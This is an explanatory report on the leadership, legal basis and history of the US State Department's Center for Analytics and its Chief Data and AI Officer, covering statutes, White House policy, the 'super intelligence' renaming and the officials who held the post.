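# Leadership of the State Department's Center for Analytics and the Chief Data and AI Officer

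## The Center for Analytics and the job of Chief Data Officer

The Center for Analytics (CfA) is the US State Department's central office for data analysis and for the department's own use of artificial intelligence. It builds dashboards and other tools for diplomats and managers, trains staff to work with data, and manages StateChat, the department's internal chatbot. Its head was at first the Chief Data Officer (CDO), a post that federal law requires in every agency, and by November 2023 held the wider title of Chief Data and AI Officer (CDAO).

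The department opened the Center on January 16, 2020, with a presentation at its Washington headquarters. Jim Schwab, who directed the parent office, said there that the Center's purpose was to "infuse a culture of data into our thinking", according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Data for Diplomacy* (2020). Embassy staff have to prepare for about 600 trips by congressional delegations each year. Janice deGarmo, the acting CDO, gave the audience examples, including Congressional Insights, a dashboard that drew on 40 datasets to show a legislator's bills, past travel and likely interests in one place. The Center had also built a platform that tracked Chinese activities around the world. DeGarmo told Federal News Network for *Two data analysis roles, one ultimate goal* that the platform combined public indices, the department's reporting and intelligence, and that intelligence agencies were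 also using it.

State had a central data office mostly because its data was disorganized. The department had more than 75,000 employees across 191 countries and 39 bureaus, and many of them could not get trustworthy data in time to use it, according to its action plan, *Data Informed Diplomacy* (2020). Bureaus held their data separately, and officials often considered privacy only late in the process of sharing it. At the plan's start, the new central catalog held four datasets, against a target of 41 by September 2021, and no bureau had named a data liaison. In March 2020 the Center helped set up a COVID-19 team that tracked some 4,000 events. The department was then trying to bring home tens of thousands of Americans, according to the Federal CDO Council's *CDAT* (2021).

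The Center began as one of three directorates in the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions, as FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a ‘strategic milestone’* reported at the launch. That office worked for the Under Secretary for Management, and its director ranked with an assistant secretary, according to the State Department's *Office of Management Strategy and Solutions* page from 2023, which also calls the office the department's internal management consultant. So the head of the Center sat a layer below the office's director, and outside the bureau that ran the department's computers. (The department later moved the Center into that bureau, now called Diplomatic Technology.)

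### What the law asks for

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) became law in January 2019. Its section on data officers, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires the head of each agency to designate a Chief Data Officer (CDO) who is not a political appointee and has demonstrated training and experience in managing, analyzing and protecting data. The section lists 14 functions for the CDO. The CDO is responsible for data throughout its life cycle, standardizes formats, publishes data as the law allows, and works with the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who runs the agency's information technology, to remove technical barriers to access. The CDO must also help the agency use its data as fully as possible, including for cybersecurity and better operations. Every year the CDO reports to two congressional committees on any requirement the agency could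 not meet.

A July 2019 memorandum from the Executive Office of the President gave agencies until July 13 of that year to name a CDO and until September 30 to establish a data governance body chaired by the CDO. According to State's action plan, the department created its body, the Enterprise Data Council, in January 2020 and held the first meeting in February. By those dates, the department was about four months late.

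The 14 functions don't require a CDO to run a team of analysts, but State chose to include analytics in the job. The Federal CDO Council's *The Progress and Promise of Federal Enterprise Analytics* (2023) reports that State had pockets of good analysts but no central body to guide or support them. To address this, a working group of specialists made the CDO responsible for data management, "data culture-building" and department-wide analytics, with data infrastructure shared with the CIO. The council's case study doesn't give the argument for this decision, but State probably reasoned that having analysts and engineers would let the CDO offer bureaus something useful in exchange for their data. A CDO who only wrote standards would depend on the goodwill of bureaus that had little reason to share.

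Among 13 large agencies that answered the council's 2023 survey, two CDOs were primarily accountable for agency-wide analytics, five had managerial responsibility for it, four were partners in someone else's program, and two had no practical role. At State, the CDO also ran the Center from the start. deGarmo held both jobs in an acting capacity, and Matthew Graviss, the first permanent CDO, was appointed to both, according to the announcement carried by CDO Magazine.

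The CDO did not get the power to compel cooperation. The Enterprise Data Council works by consensus, and disputes its members cannot settle go to the Under Secretary for Management or a senior governance board, according to a summary of its charter in GovCDOIQ's *Department of State Enterprise Data Council Charter*. Dan Spokojny, who runs commentary on foreign policy reform at the group fp21, pointed out this weakness early, in *State's New Data Strategy* (2021). The Pentagon's data strategy, he noted, gave its CDO access to all of that department's data, but State's included no such rule, so a regional bureau could refuse to hand over its data.

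### The 2021 strategy and its campaigns

That strategy, the department's first Enterprise Data Strategy, came out in September 2021 and was signed by Brian McKeon, then Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources. The 18-page document followed a year of assessment in which the Center and the council took input from hundreds of employees and more than 25 outside experts, as Graviss told Nextgov for *State Department Wants Data at the Core of its Strategic and Diplomatic Operations* (2021). The three-year strategy set four goals: a workforce that routinely uses data, faster decisions through analytics, better data management, and stronger governance.

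Spokojny welcomed the document as potentially the biggest upgrade to American diplomacy in a generation, but thought it offered much more vision than operational detail. The department put that detail in an implementation plan, which it kept private. Graviss did disclose that every six months the Center would concentrate its people on two topics, one from foreign policy and one from management, and try to produce something useful on each. The department called these efforts campaigns.

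They were designed with office politics in mind. In *How do you make the State Department data-driven?*, an opinion piece written a year after the strategy was signed, Graviss and Garrett Berntsen, the deputy CDO, argued that nobody gets excited about a working group on data quality, but people will turn up for a problem they already care about, and senior leaders will clear obstacles for it. Their rule of thumb, "12-8-4", was to plan twelve things and finish eight, which would still be four more than anyone thought possible.

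One of the first two campaigns, which ran from October 2021 to the spring of 2022, dealt with diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the department's own workforce. It is a good example of the CDO's job before the title included AI, because so little of the work was technical. Leaders wanted to know who worked at State and whether some groups faced barriers in hiring, promotion or awards. The department already had relevant personnel records but lacked a rule about who could see them, and in what form, without exposing individual employees.

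So the campaign team had to negotiate before it could build much. It worked with the department's new diversity office, the personnel bureau, the civil rights office and the lawyers to write a policy for releasing workforce data within the limits of privacy law. Graviss and Berntsen call it the first of its kind in the US government. The team then produced an interactive dashboard and a baseline report on the makeup of the workforce, and made the report available to the whole department. None of this needed machine learning, and the two officials stress that an algorithm is the wrong thing to deliver to a customer who needs a new data policy. The policy outlasted the campaign, and by late 2023 it had its own chapter in a new data volume of the department's rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual.

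The team delivered what it had promised, which many government data projects fail to do. The only evidence Graviss and Berntsen give of the project's effect on the department is a comment from an unnamed ambassador, who called the report the most transparent information on the subject in a 30-year career. They give no figure for any change in hiring or promotion, and six months would have been too soon to find one.

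The other opening campaign covered competition with China. Graviss (2022) reported in *Key Mile Marker Reached on Road to State Department’s Data Maturity* that by June 2022 the campaign had produced a new suite of analytical tools and added dozens of datasets to the catalog, and that a new awards program for data projects had drawn 118 submissions from around the department. Graviss and Berntsen list a platform for tracking Chinese activities among the achievements, but deGarmo had described such a platform in early 2020, well before the strategy existed. The campaign may have rebuilt it, or the two officials may have been crediting the strategy with older work.

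Later rounds covered cybersecurity, the United Nations and other multilateral bodies, climate, and embassy operations. The CDO's work in these years already included AI, though the title mentioned only data. The 2021 strategy called for pilots of AI and machine learning, and the China campaign combined an expert survey with an algorithm to recommend foreign aid projects. The Center also had a prototype that used machine learning to draw insights from millions of diplomatic cables. By early 2023 it had compiled the department's first public inventory of AI uses, and it housed the Responsible AI Official, who reviews such uses for compliance, according to the State Department's data page.

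### AI inside the department and AI diplomacy

The Center has never been in charge of American policy on AI toward other countries. In 2023 that was the job of the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which the department had set up in April 2022. Its head, Nathaniel Fick, was an ambassador-at-large who also oversaw the envoy's office for emerging technology. When Fick and Graviss testified together that November, Fick told the senators that the bureau dealt with foreign audiences, while Graviss worked on "AI deployment within the Department". The transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), shows that Fick's work included a G7 code of conduct for AI developers and the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

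"Internal" covers any tool the department itself uses, whether for office administration or diplomacy. *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer* (Graviss, 2023) described an administrative example, a machine learning system that helps decide which old cables to declassify. It also described a data scientist who went with the American delegation to the 2022 UN climate conference and modeled other countries' proposals during the talks. Negotiating with other governments over how companies should build AI is external, whatever tools the negotiators bring.

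Nobody has inherited all of Fick's portfolio. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved the cyber bureau from the Deputy Secretary's office to the department's economic side, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). The reorganization then split the bureau into three entities and cut its staff. In *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, Matishak (2026) reported that Fick's old post was empty from the start of the second Trump administration until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on August 7, 2026, and that it was unclear how much influence the job still carried. A former State employee writes in *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted* that the department "dismantled" the bureau in July 2025. In *Statement of Adam Cassady*, Cassady (2026) told senators in April that the bureau plays a central role in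 supply chains, trusted technology and international standards, and named AI among the technologies at stake.

Two other officials also work on AI. Anny Vu leads a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose remit includes the misuse of AI, according to Expert Insights' *US State Department Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, has made the public case to other governments. His *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues against an idea he attributes to the United Nations, that every country should build its own AI. The cyber bureau is now on the economic side of the department, so Cassady probably reports to Helberg, who appears to be the senior voice on AI policy abroad. The Center kept the internal AI work through these changes. In October 2026 the product owner for StateChat was still on its staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How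 the State Department is Putting AI to Work*.

### Evidence about the post

Statutes and White House memoranda are the firmest evidence on the post, but they establish only what State had to do, by when, and what sort of person could hold the job. Other sources are needed to determine whether the department complied. For example, the Enterprise Data Council started late, which is evident only from comparing the department's own action plan with the White House deadline.

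Biographies and announcements are generally reliable for names, titles and dates. Interviews, opinion pieces and testimony show how the officials understood their work, which statutes do not, but most come from people with an interest in defending their office and its budget. Testimony deserves somewhat more weight than the other two because senators can ask follow-up questions and the answers stay on the record.

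Internal rules state who is supposed to decide when bureaus disagree, and usage figures measure activity. *Improving Data Utilization in Diplomacy* (Chen, 2025) concludes that State had largely met its data goals, citing training, hiring, AI use cases and data assets. Those are real achievements, but an office could do well on all of them without changing how ambassadors make decisions.

In October 2026, the State Department ordered staff in an internal cable to write "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). As a result, the post's name in press releases since then may not match its name in the law.

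## How the data officer became the AI officer: statutes and White House policy

The State Department's data office worked with AI for years before it had an AI title. Between 2020 and 2025, the White House and Congress each began requiring a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), an official responsible for an agency's own use of AI. A president can withdraw the White House policy, which covers agencies generally, but only Congress can repeal the separate law it wrote for the State Department.

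### The first proposals

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, covered federal agencies' own use of AI but did not create chief AI officers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first to require them, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

Two senators had proposed an AI officer for State four and a half months before Biden's order. Bob Menendez and Jim Risch, then the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced S. 2043, the *Department of State Authorization Act of 2023*, on June 15, 2023. Most of the bill's text on this subject is about data. Its findings describe AI and machine learning as promising, but call sound data management "a core competency necessary for data-driven decisionmaking". They also list the four goals of State's 2021 data strategy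 and call them "laudable". The senators seem to have thought of the AI officer as an addition to a data program they already liked.

Congress put the proposal into the annual defense authorization act as section 6303, and Biden signed the act on December 22, 2023. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303* reproduces the enacted text, which matches the June bill almost word for word. The one substantive difference is in the officer's first duty. The bill had the officer overseeing AI meant "to improve policy, programs, and management operations". The act leaves policymaking to people and gives AI the more modest role of supporting programs and management and helping "inform decisions by policymakers".

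The neighboring section changed more, and it left the department's CDO with less authority than first proposed. S. 2043 would have placed a Bureau Chief Data Officer in each regional bureau and seven other named offices, all reporting to the CDO. The enacted version, section 6302, extends the program to every bureau and bars a bureau from satisfying it by giving the title to someone already on its staff. But the new officers report to their own bureau's leadership, and the CDO only oversees the program. State's 2021 strategy had given the CDO no right to a bureau's data, so a reporting line into every bureau would have been a real gain in power.

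### The statute, clause by clause

Section 6303 added a five-paragraph subsection (n) to 22 U.S.C. 2651a, the federal statute on how the State Department is organized. The text is in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

The first provides that "there shall be" a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer in the department, so a Secretary of State cannot lawfully abolish the post through a reorganization. Congress gave the department 180 days to produce a plan for the bureau data officers but set no deadline for filling this post, possibly because someone at State was already doing the work.

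The same paragraph provides that the post "may be dual-hatted" with that of the CDO, meaning that one person may hold both. A Secretary could instead split the jobs, and a separate AI officer could then be a political appointee. The Evidence Act bars political appointees from serving as CDO, and therefore from holding both posts, but subsection (n) has no such bar for the AI officer. The AI officer must belong to the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top rank of the civil service, whose members are mostly career officials but include some political appointees.

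The second paragraph gives the officer two principal duties. One is to "evaluate, oversee, and, if appropriate, facilitate the responsible adoption" of AI and machine learning. The words "if appropriate" let the officer conclude that some uses of AI should not go ahead, but not stop a bureau that disagrees. Subsection (n) contains no veto, no budget and no penalty for a bureau that ignores the officer.

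The other duty is to serve as the Secretary of State's principal adviser on the ethics of using AI and advanced analytics in diplomacy. But Congress did not require the officer to report to the Secretary or specify how often the two should meet. When Congress passed the law, the head of the Center for Analytics sat several layers below the Secretary, and the law did not raise the post.

Under the statute, the officer "should" have demonstrated skill in data analytics, AI and machine learning, and in leading change within large, complex organizations. Congress required the officer to hold a certain rank but only recommended these skills, so a Secretary could legally choose a senior executive who knew little about AI. If the officer is also the CDO, most of this gap closes, because the Evidence Act requires a CDO to have training and experience in data. The statute does not mention diplomatic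 experience.

Under the fourth paragraph, the Chief Information Officer (CIO) "will consult" the AI officer on best practices for introducing AI across the software that the CIO's bureau manages, and for expanding its use. The CIO doesn't have to follow the AI officer's advice.

More usefully for the CIO, the same defense act requires the department to consult the CIO on every decision to approve or reject a significant new purchase of unclassified information technology, including purchases by other bureaus. "Significant" means more than $250,000 in a fiscal year, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Strengthening the Chief Information Officer of the Department of State*. For example, a regional bureau that wanted to spend $400,000 on an AI translation tool would have to consult the CIO first. Subsection (n) gives the AI officer no matching right, even for AI products. To be involved,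 the AI officer would have to rely on the general duty to oversee AI, on department rules, or on hearing about the purchase from the CIO.

The last paragraph defines artificial intelligence by pointing to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019.

### White House policy, and what survived its revocation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on managing their AI, followed Biden's order with memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It required every agency to have a chief AI officer to oversee the AI it used (Tu, 2024, *US federal agencies now required to have chief AI officer*). OMB told these officers to coordinate their agency's use of AI, encourage innovation and manage risk. These duties overlap heavily with those in State's statute, though OMB put more weight on managing risk and Congress put more on giving the Secretary ethical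 advice.

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order. *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), an order Trump signed that December, describes the earlier policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025, but the new memo kept the chief AI officer posts and required the OMB director to set up a council of these officers within 90 days. According to GovCIO Media, the council coordinates AI work between agencies, checks compliance and promotes shared tools. It closes after five years unless the OMB director extends it.

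The revocation removed the presidential order behind the AI officers at other agencies, and for about ten weeks their posts depended on a memorandum from the previous administration. State's post was safer because the December 2023 act had created it and set the holder's rank and both duties. State could lose only what came solely from the White House, such as OMB's particular instructions on managing risk.

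White House policy has also given agencies more freedom to choose who does the job. At Commerce and Labor, one person is both CIO and chief AI officer. The Environmental Protection Agency gave the AI job to its chief technology officer, while Agriculture, like State, combined it with the data officer's job. State's law does not expressly forbid making the CIO the AI officer as well, but that would be absurd, because the law would then require the CIO to consult himself or herself.

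Neither the statutes nor White House policy has kept the posts filled. In its October 2026 survey, GovCIO Media listed the AI chief as unknown at six agencies, including Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. At State, Amy Ritualo had held both posts in an acting capacity since January 2025.

### When the titles merged

Matthew Graviss was already using the combined title, Chief Data and AI Officer (CDAO), when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on November 15, 2023. That was 16 days after Biden's order, 37 days before the statute and about four months before OMB's memorandum. In the fall of 2022, Graviss's deputy was still writing under the title deputy CDO. The department therefore changed the title in the roughly 13 months between, but the exact date is uncertain.

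State more likely gave its data officer responsibility for AI on its own initiative, or with S. 2043 in mind, than in response to the order. The bill had been before the committee since June and described the same arrangement, with one person holding both jobs. A response to the order would have been quick for a department that had set up its data council four months late. The department needed nobody's permission, because 22 U.S.C. 2651a lets the Secretary delegate functions to department officials unless another law prevents it, and no law prevented this assignment.

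On this reading, State already had an AI officer in practice, and Congress made half of that existing arrangement compulsory. This was still worth doing, because a new Secretary can take away a title that a predecessor gave. Within 13 months of the act, a new administration had taken office and revoked the other source of the requirement.

The combined title also obscured that there were still two legal posts. The Federal CDO Council's *CDO Symposium Program Book* lists Graviss as "Chief Data Officer and Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". An archived State Department description of the AI post, which GovCIO Media quotes, is about making data "accessible, interoperable and actionable". The same description could have been used for the old data job.

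### The December 2025 act

Congress first used State's combined title in two provisions that became law on December 18, 2025. They are part of a State Department authorization act that Congress attached to that year's defense bill, Public Law 119-60. Risch and Senator Jeanne Shaheen had offered such an act as an amendment in September (Congressional Record, 2025). The act that passed was a compromise, much smaller than the nine-bill package that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *FY26 NDAA Includes State Department Authorization Act for Fifth Straight Year* (2026).

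Section 5301 authorizes a Post Data Program for embassies and other diplomatic posts, under the "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer" (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 5301*). The program aims to build a data and AI culture at posts, connect their data with headquarters and make their work more efficient. Congress titled it a pilot but specified no end date, number of posts or dedicated funding.

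In 2023 Congress had ordered the Secretary to establish the bureau data officer program. This time the Secretary "is authorized" to establish the program, and so may decline, but "shall" send Congress a plan for it within 180 days. The plan must cover how State would hire data and AI officers at posts and find the resources to keep the program going. The committees most likely wanted to see a design and a cost before making the program mandatory.

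The plan was due on June 16, 2026, counting from the enactment date given in PolicyRisk's *Post Data Pilot Program*. The first progress report was due the same day, and three more annual reports are to follow. Congress required State to send the plan and the reports to four committees but not to publish them, so a missed deadline would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Section 5174 could matter more to the officer's standing. It provides that the CIO and the CDAO "should work collaboratively" on governing the department's budget, technology and data across bureaus, and that both should "report directly to the Deputy Secretary". It also provides that the Deputy Secretary should settle budget and management disputes left unresolved at lower levels. Under the charter of State's data council, disputes over data had gone to the Under Secretary for Management or a senior board, so the section would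 move some of them up a level.

Whether State has to do any of this depends on the word "should". In statutes, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" gives advice. There is some case for reading section 5174 as more than advice, because the reporting line is specific, it appears under the heading "Organization", and Congress did not label the section a "sense of Congress", the usual formula for an opinion without legal force. S. 2043 had used that label in 2023 for a vaguer section with almost the same title.

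But Congress has used different language to fix reporting lines at State before. Under the same section of the code that creates the AI officer, the head of the cyber bureau "shall report to the Deputy Secretary". At least 15 days before moving that official under someone else, the Secretary must consult two committees and send them a written justification. The head of the sanctions office "shall" report directly to the Secretary. Section 5174 has no comparable "shall" and no such procedure, although Congress used "shall" to require a plan in section 5301 of the same act.

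The advisory reading is therefore much better. A Secretary who kept the CDAO at a lower level would not break the law, though the committees could fairly question the decision at the next hearing. This matters now because the department has placed the Center inside the CIO's bureau, while section 5174 treats the CDAO and the CIO as equals.

### "Super intelligence"

Nine months after Congress adopted State's title, Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that he would "officially" rename artificial intelligence because the existing name made it sound fake. The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary in the State bureau that handles the United Nations, told staff by email to replace every reference to artificial intelligence with "Super Intelligence" and to use "SI" from then on. Lee (2026) reported the email for the Associated Press in *US diplomats told to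 use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. No order required the change until a week later.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29. It directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other "non-statutory materials", according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

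For now, the order changes only the terminology. Its term "super intelligence" includes whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI, which is broadly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Even a simple document classifier qualifies under that definition. State's AI officer, however, works under a separate definition from the 2019 defense act. If Congress changes one definition but not the other, the officer's legal remit could stop matching the government's general vocabulary.

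State's October cable, which DiMolfetta and Heckman reported, changes official titles but exempts legal language. The title "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer" is awkward under this rule because it is an official title and, since December 2025, also legal language.

Other agencies have settled the question in different ways. By October 19, according to GovCIO Media, NASA had an acting "chief data and super intelligence officer", Health and Human Services had an acting chief super intelligence officer, and Treasury had a chief SI officer. The same list still had Ritualo as State's acting CAIO and CDO, but it was published a day before the first reports of State's cable. On November 13, the Pentagon renamed the whole office of its Chief Digital and AI Officer the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*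 (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December.

If State applies its cable to this post, the working title should be Chief Data and Super Intelligence Officer, as at NASA. The legal titles remain Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer in the 2023 act and Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer in the 2025 act until Congress amends them.

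## Who has held the post: biographies, testimony and interviews

Three people have led the Center for Analytics. Janice deGarmo was its first leader, on an acting basis, Matthew Graviss has been its only permanent leader, and Amy Ritualo has been acting leader since early 2025. Garrett Berntsen, who gave a long interview about the office's approach, served twice as its deputy but never led it.

| Person | Position | Dates |
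|---|---|---|
| Janice deGarmo | Acting CDO | Summer 2019 to December 2020 |
| Matthew Graviss | CDO, later CDAO | December 2020 to early 2025 |
| Garrett Berntsen | Deputy CDO | 2020 to mid-2023 |
| Garrett Berntsen | Deputy CDAO | January to May 2024 |
| Amy Ritualo | Deputy | 2024 to January 2025 |
| Amy Ritualo | Acting CDAO | Since January 2025 |

### Janice deGarmo and the start of the Center

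DeGarmo was deputy director of the Center's parent office when she became acting CDO in the summer of 2019, according to Nextgov's *State Selects First Permanent Chief Data Officer* (2021). She had been a budget analyst at the Labor Department and then executive director for State's administration and information technology bureaus, according to the CDO Council's *Janice DeGarmo*.

State has called two people its first CDO. In the press release for the Center's launch, reprinted in Dataversity's *US State Department Establishes the Center for Analytics*, it said that the "first-ever Chief Data Officer" led the Center. It must have meant deGarmo, whom FedScoop named at the time as the acting CDO in charge. A year later, State used the same phrase for Graviss in an announcement carried by CDO Magazine. Graviss was the first permanent CDO, though deGarmo was the first person to do the job.

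DeGarmo also has the better claim to having set up the Center, which had been open for 11 months when Graviss arrived. State announced in January 2021 that Graviss had started the month before, and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also gave December 2020. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Graviss joined in January 2020, which would make him the Center's founding head, but it probably gave the month of the announcement with the wrong year.

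DeGarmo became Graviss's boss. State promoted her to director of the parent office in December 2020, after she spent many months recruiting a permanent CDO. By then the Center had worked on more than 50 projects and had "a very long backlog", she told Nextgov. To address it, she wanted employees across the department to have the data, tools and skills to do more of the analysis themselves. She later left State for the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University.

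### Matthew Graviss

Graviss has a doctorate in systems engineering from George Washington University. He spent 13 years at the Department of Homeland Security, the last two and a half as the first CDO of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), where he ran data management and analytics for a workforce of 20,000, according to the CDO Council's *Matthew Graviss*. He had also worked at Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). GovCon Wire calls him "the director" of the TSA, but an administrator runs that agency, so he must have been one of several directors there.

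According to the CDO Council's biography, he became Chief Data and AI Officer in December 2020, but the job covered only data then and the AI title came later. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's chairman, introduced him at the November 2023 hearing and said that State had "recently" selected him as its first AI officer as well. MeriTalk dates the change to after Biden's order of October 30, but its article has the wrong start date, so it is weak evidence. State's slow compliance with earlier mandates makes the order a less likely trigger, but the article and Cardin's remark together make it more plausible.

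### The November 2023 hearing

Graviss testified beside Nathaniel Fick, then the head of the cyber bureau, for 81 minutes. Nine senators asked questions, but Graviss answered only four of the senators, because most of the discussion was about China, Europe and regulation, which were Fick's subjects.

In *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, Graviss (2023) said that bureaus wanted more help with data and AI than before, and that the department was training and hiring people to provide it. Graviss also said that the work had already produced results, and that all of this required good data and rules for responsible use.

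He reported that the Center had received more than 350 requests for support in three years, about ten a month, and had done projects with over 48 bureaus and offices. He did not say how many requests the Center accepted or completed, so the request count measures interest in the Center better than its output.

On skills, he said employees had taken 62,000 hours of related training. That averages about 47 minutes each for the workforce of 80,000 that Graviss cited the following year, though some employees presumably took whole courses and many took none. In written answers after the hearing, he added that State had brought in nearly 60 data scientists and digital fellows.

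The most specific result was the system for declassifying old diplomatic cables. People had reviewed every cable by hand, which took thousands of staff hours. The new model sorts cables into those to declassify, those to keep classified and those that need a human decision. In the department's tests, it was over 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review, even counting the time for human oversight.

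Speaking at the hearing, Graviss described the second figure differently, as a 60 percent cut in human effort. A review that takes ten hours would take four with 60 percent less effort, but six and a quarter if the work were done 60 percent faster.

The accuracy figure is harder to judge because the testimony does not separate cables wrongly kept secret from cables wrongly released. No senator asked about the error rate. A cable wrongly kept secret can be reviewed again later, but the department cannot take back a secret it has released. Delay is also risky, because the law automatically declassifies any document that nobody reviews by the deadline. Graviss said the model would let the department review every cable in time, which is a good argument for using it even if it makes some errors.

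Jim Risch, the senior Republican, said in his opening statement that data-driven diplomacy "cannot just be a talking point" and that the department had to change course when the evidence showed a policy wasn't working. Graviss gave examples of data helping the department pursue existing policies better: analysts helped negotiators at a climate conference, satellite images documented war crimes in Ukraine, and an analysis of United Nations votes helped diplomats choose their priorities. He named no policy that the department had dropped or reversed because of its data.

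Risch later asked what "the AI police" would look like, meaning how anyone could make other countries behave. Graviss limited his answer to the State Department itself, describing its AI policy and an official whose testing team includes a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

Jeanne Shaheen asked how the department would keep AI from perpetuating bias. Graviss answered in fairly general terms that it should train employees to recognize the problem, use data whose quality it can check, and write requirements into software contracts. Shaheen then raised visa and passport delays, the complaint her office hears most, and Graviss said the passport office was not using AI. Asked what he needed to expand the successful pilots, he said infrastructure and people, and that one was little use without the other.

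John Barrasso asked whether TikTok was feeding American data to Chinese AI. Graviss responded instead that State's own employees might put sensitive information into tools on the open web. He wanted training to discourage this and wanted the department to move "aggressively" to bring such tools onto systems it controlled. Chris Van Hollen asked about the international committees that set technical standards. Graviss mentioned a bureau data officer who was analyzing elections in international bodies to help get Americans onto the right committees.

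The Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript also includes his written answers to Cardin, where he was more open about difficulties. He wrote that the government was generally at a disadvantage against private employers in hiring, and that State was looking at special incentive pay. He also reported that climate data scientists had cut the time to create briefing materials on 190 countries from nine hours to nine seconds. That probably counts only the time to produce the documents, not to check them.

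### Secure tools early

Graviss explained his approach most fully on June 28, 2024, at an event for employees with Secretary of State Antony Blinken. He said State's technology plan was to "get it out, make sure it's secure, let people learn, explore". The best uses would then emerge, he said, and his office would make them available to everyone else. In *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, Blinken (2024) similarly told employees to "just get started."

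This was a change from the campaigns of 2021 and 2022, when the Center concentrated its specialists on a few chosen topics. A general-purpose chatbot has too many possible uses for a central office to think of them all. Graviss said that every embassy has somebody who can play the guitar, though it's in nobody's job description, and that he was finding every embassy also had somebody who could work with AI. His team could analyze tens of thousands of the requests that employees typed into StateChat, learn how the heaviest users worked and turn this into training for others.

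The approach is sensible for drafting emails or summarizing news, where the user can easily judge the result. It is riskier for some of the uses that the two men praised. Blinken described a demonstration in which an officer new to an embassy takes over the energy portfolio and has AI summarize 30 of a predecessor's cables in about five seconds, instead of spending days or weeks on them. A newcomer would be less likely than an experienced officer to notice if the summary left out something important, and studying what employees type wouldn't reveal the omission either.

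Accounts of Graviss's departure differ by a month. GovCIO Media reports that Ritualo took over in January 2025, after Graviss left, while GovCon Wire dates his resignation to February. FedScoop's *State Department’s top data and AI official departs* refers to Blinken as the "then-Secretary", so the news came out after the administration changed on January 20. The most likely explanation is that Ritualo took over the duties in late January and Graviss's resignation took effect in February. Graviss had held the post for just over four years and later joined the software company Atlassian.

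### Garrett Berntsen, the deputy

Berntsen served five years in the Army, deploying twice to Afghanistan, and then worked as a consultant at Deloitte, where State was one of his clients. He became deputy CDO in 2020. In mid-2023 he moved to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, as a director for technology and national security. About eight months later he was back in his old job with what he called "a slightly updated title", deputy Chief Data and AI Officer, as Rascon reported for MeriTalk.

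Berntsen left again in May 2024. He wrote in a farewell post that when the Center first pitched data science for diplomacy, people "often struggled to keep a straight face", according to ExecutiveGov's *State Department Deputy Chief Data & AI Officer Garrett Berntsen Stepping Down*. He went to the office of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose undated biography, *Garrett Berntsen*, lists him as the deputy for "Scaled Capabilities". DeGarmo and then Graviss headed State's office while Berntsen was deputy, but readers could easily mistake him for a former head because the Pentagon and State abbreviate their titles identically.

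In *The Future of AI Diplomacy*, a March 2024 interview with Jordan Schneider on ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and China, Berntsen describes two pitches to diplomats. The easy one is that AI can take over repetitive tasks and give them more time with foreign officials. The harder one is that analysis can make them better negotiators. He compares the second to baseball, where statistics can't hit a home run but can help assemble the best team.

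When an analysis contradicts an officer with 30 years of experience, Berntsen suggests treating the disagreement as useful. All models are wrong in some way, he says, so the analyst and the officer should work out why they differ, and both may learn something. This is more modest and more convincing than his baseball comparison. A baseball team plays many games a year, each with a clear winner, so it soon finds out whether its statistics were any good. Diplomats negotiate far fewer comparable agreements and may argue for years over whether one succeeded.

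Schneider suggested simulating the 15 members of the UN Security Council 10,000 times to find the strategy that would win the most votes. Berntsen said that one bureau did use modeling and simulations, but to prepare its negotiators for the later effects of a decision. He thought a simulation like Schneider's could happen but doubted that society was ready for it. He guessed that AI systems might negotiate at the UN in his grandchildren's time, and said even that seemed crazy to him.

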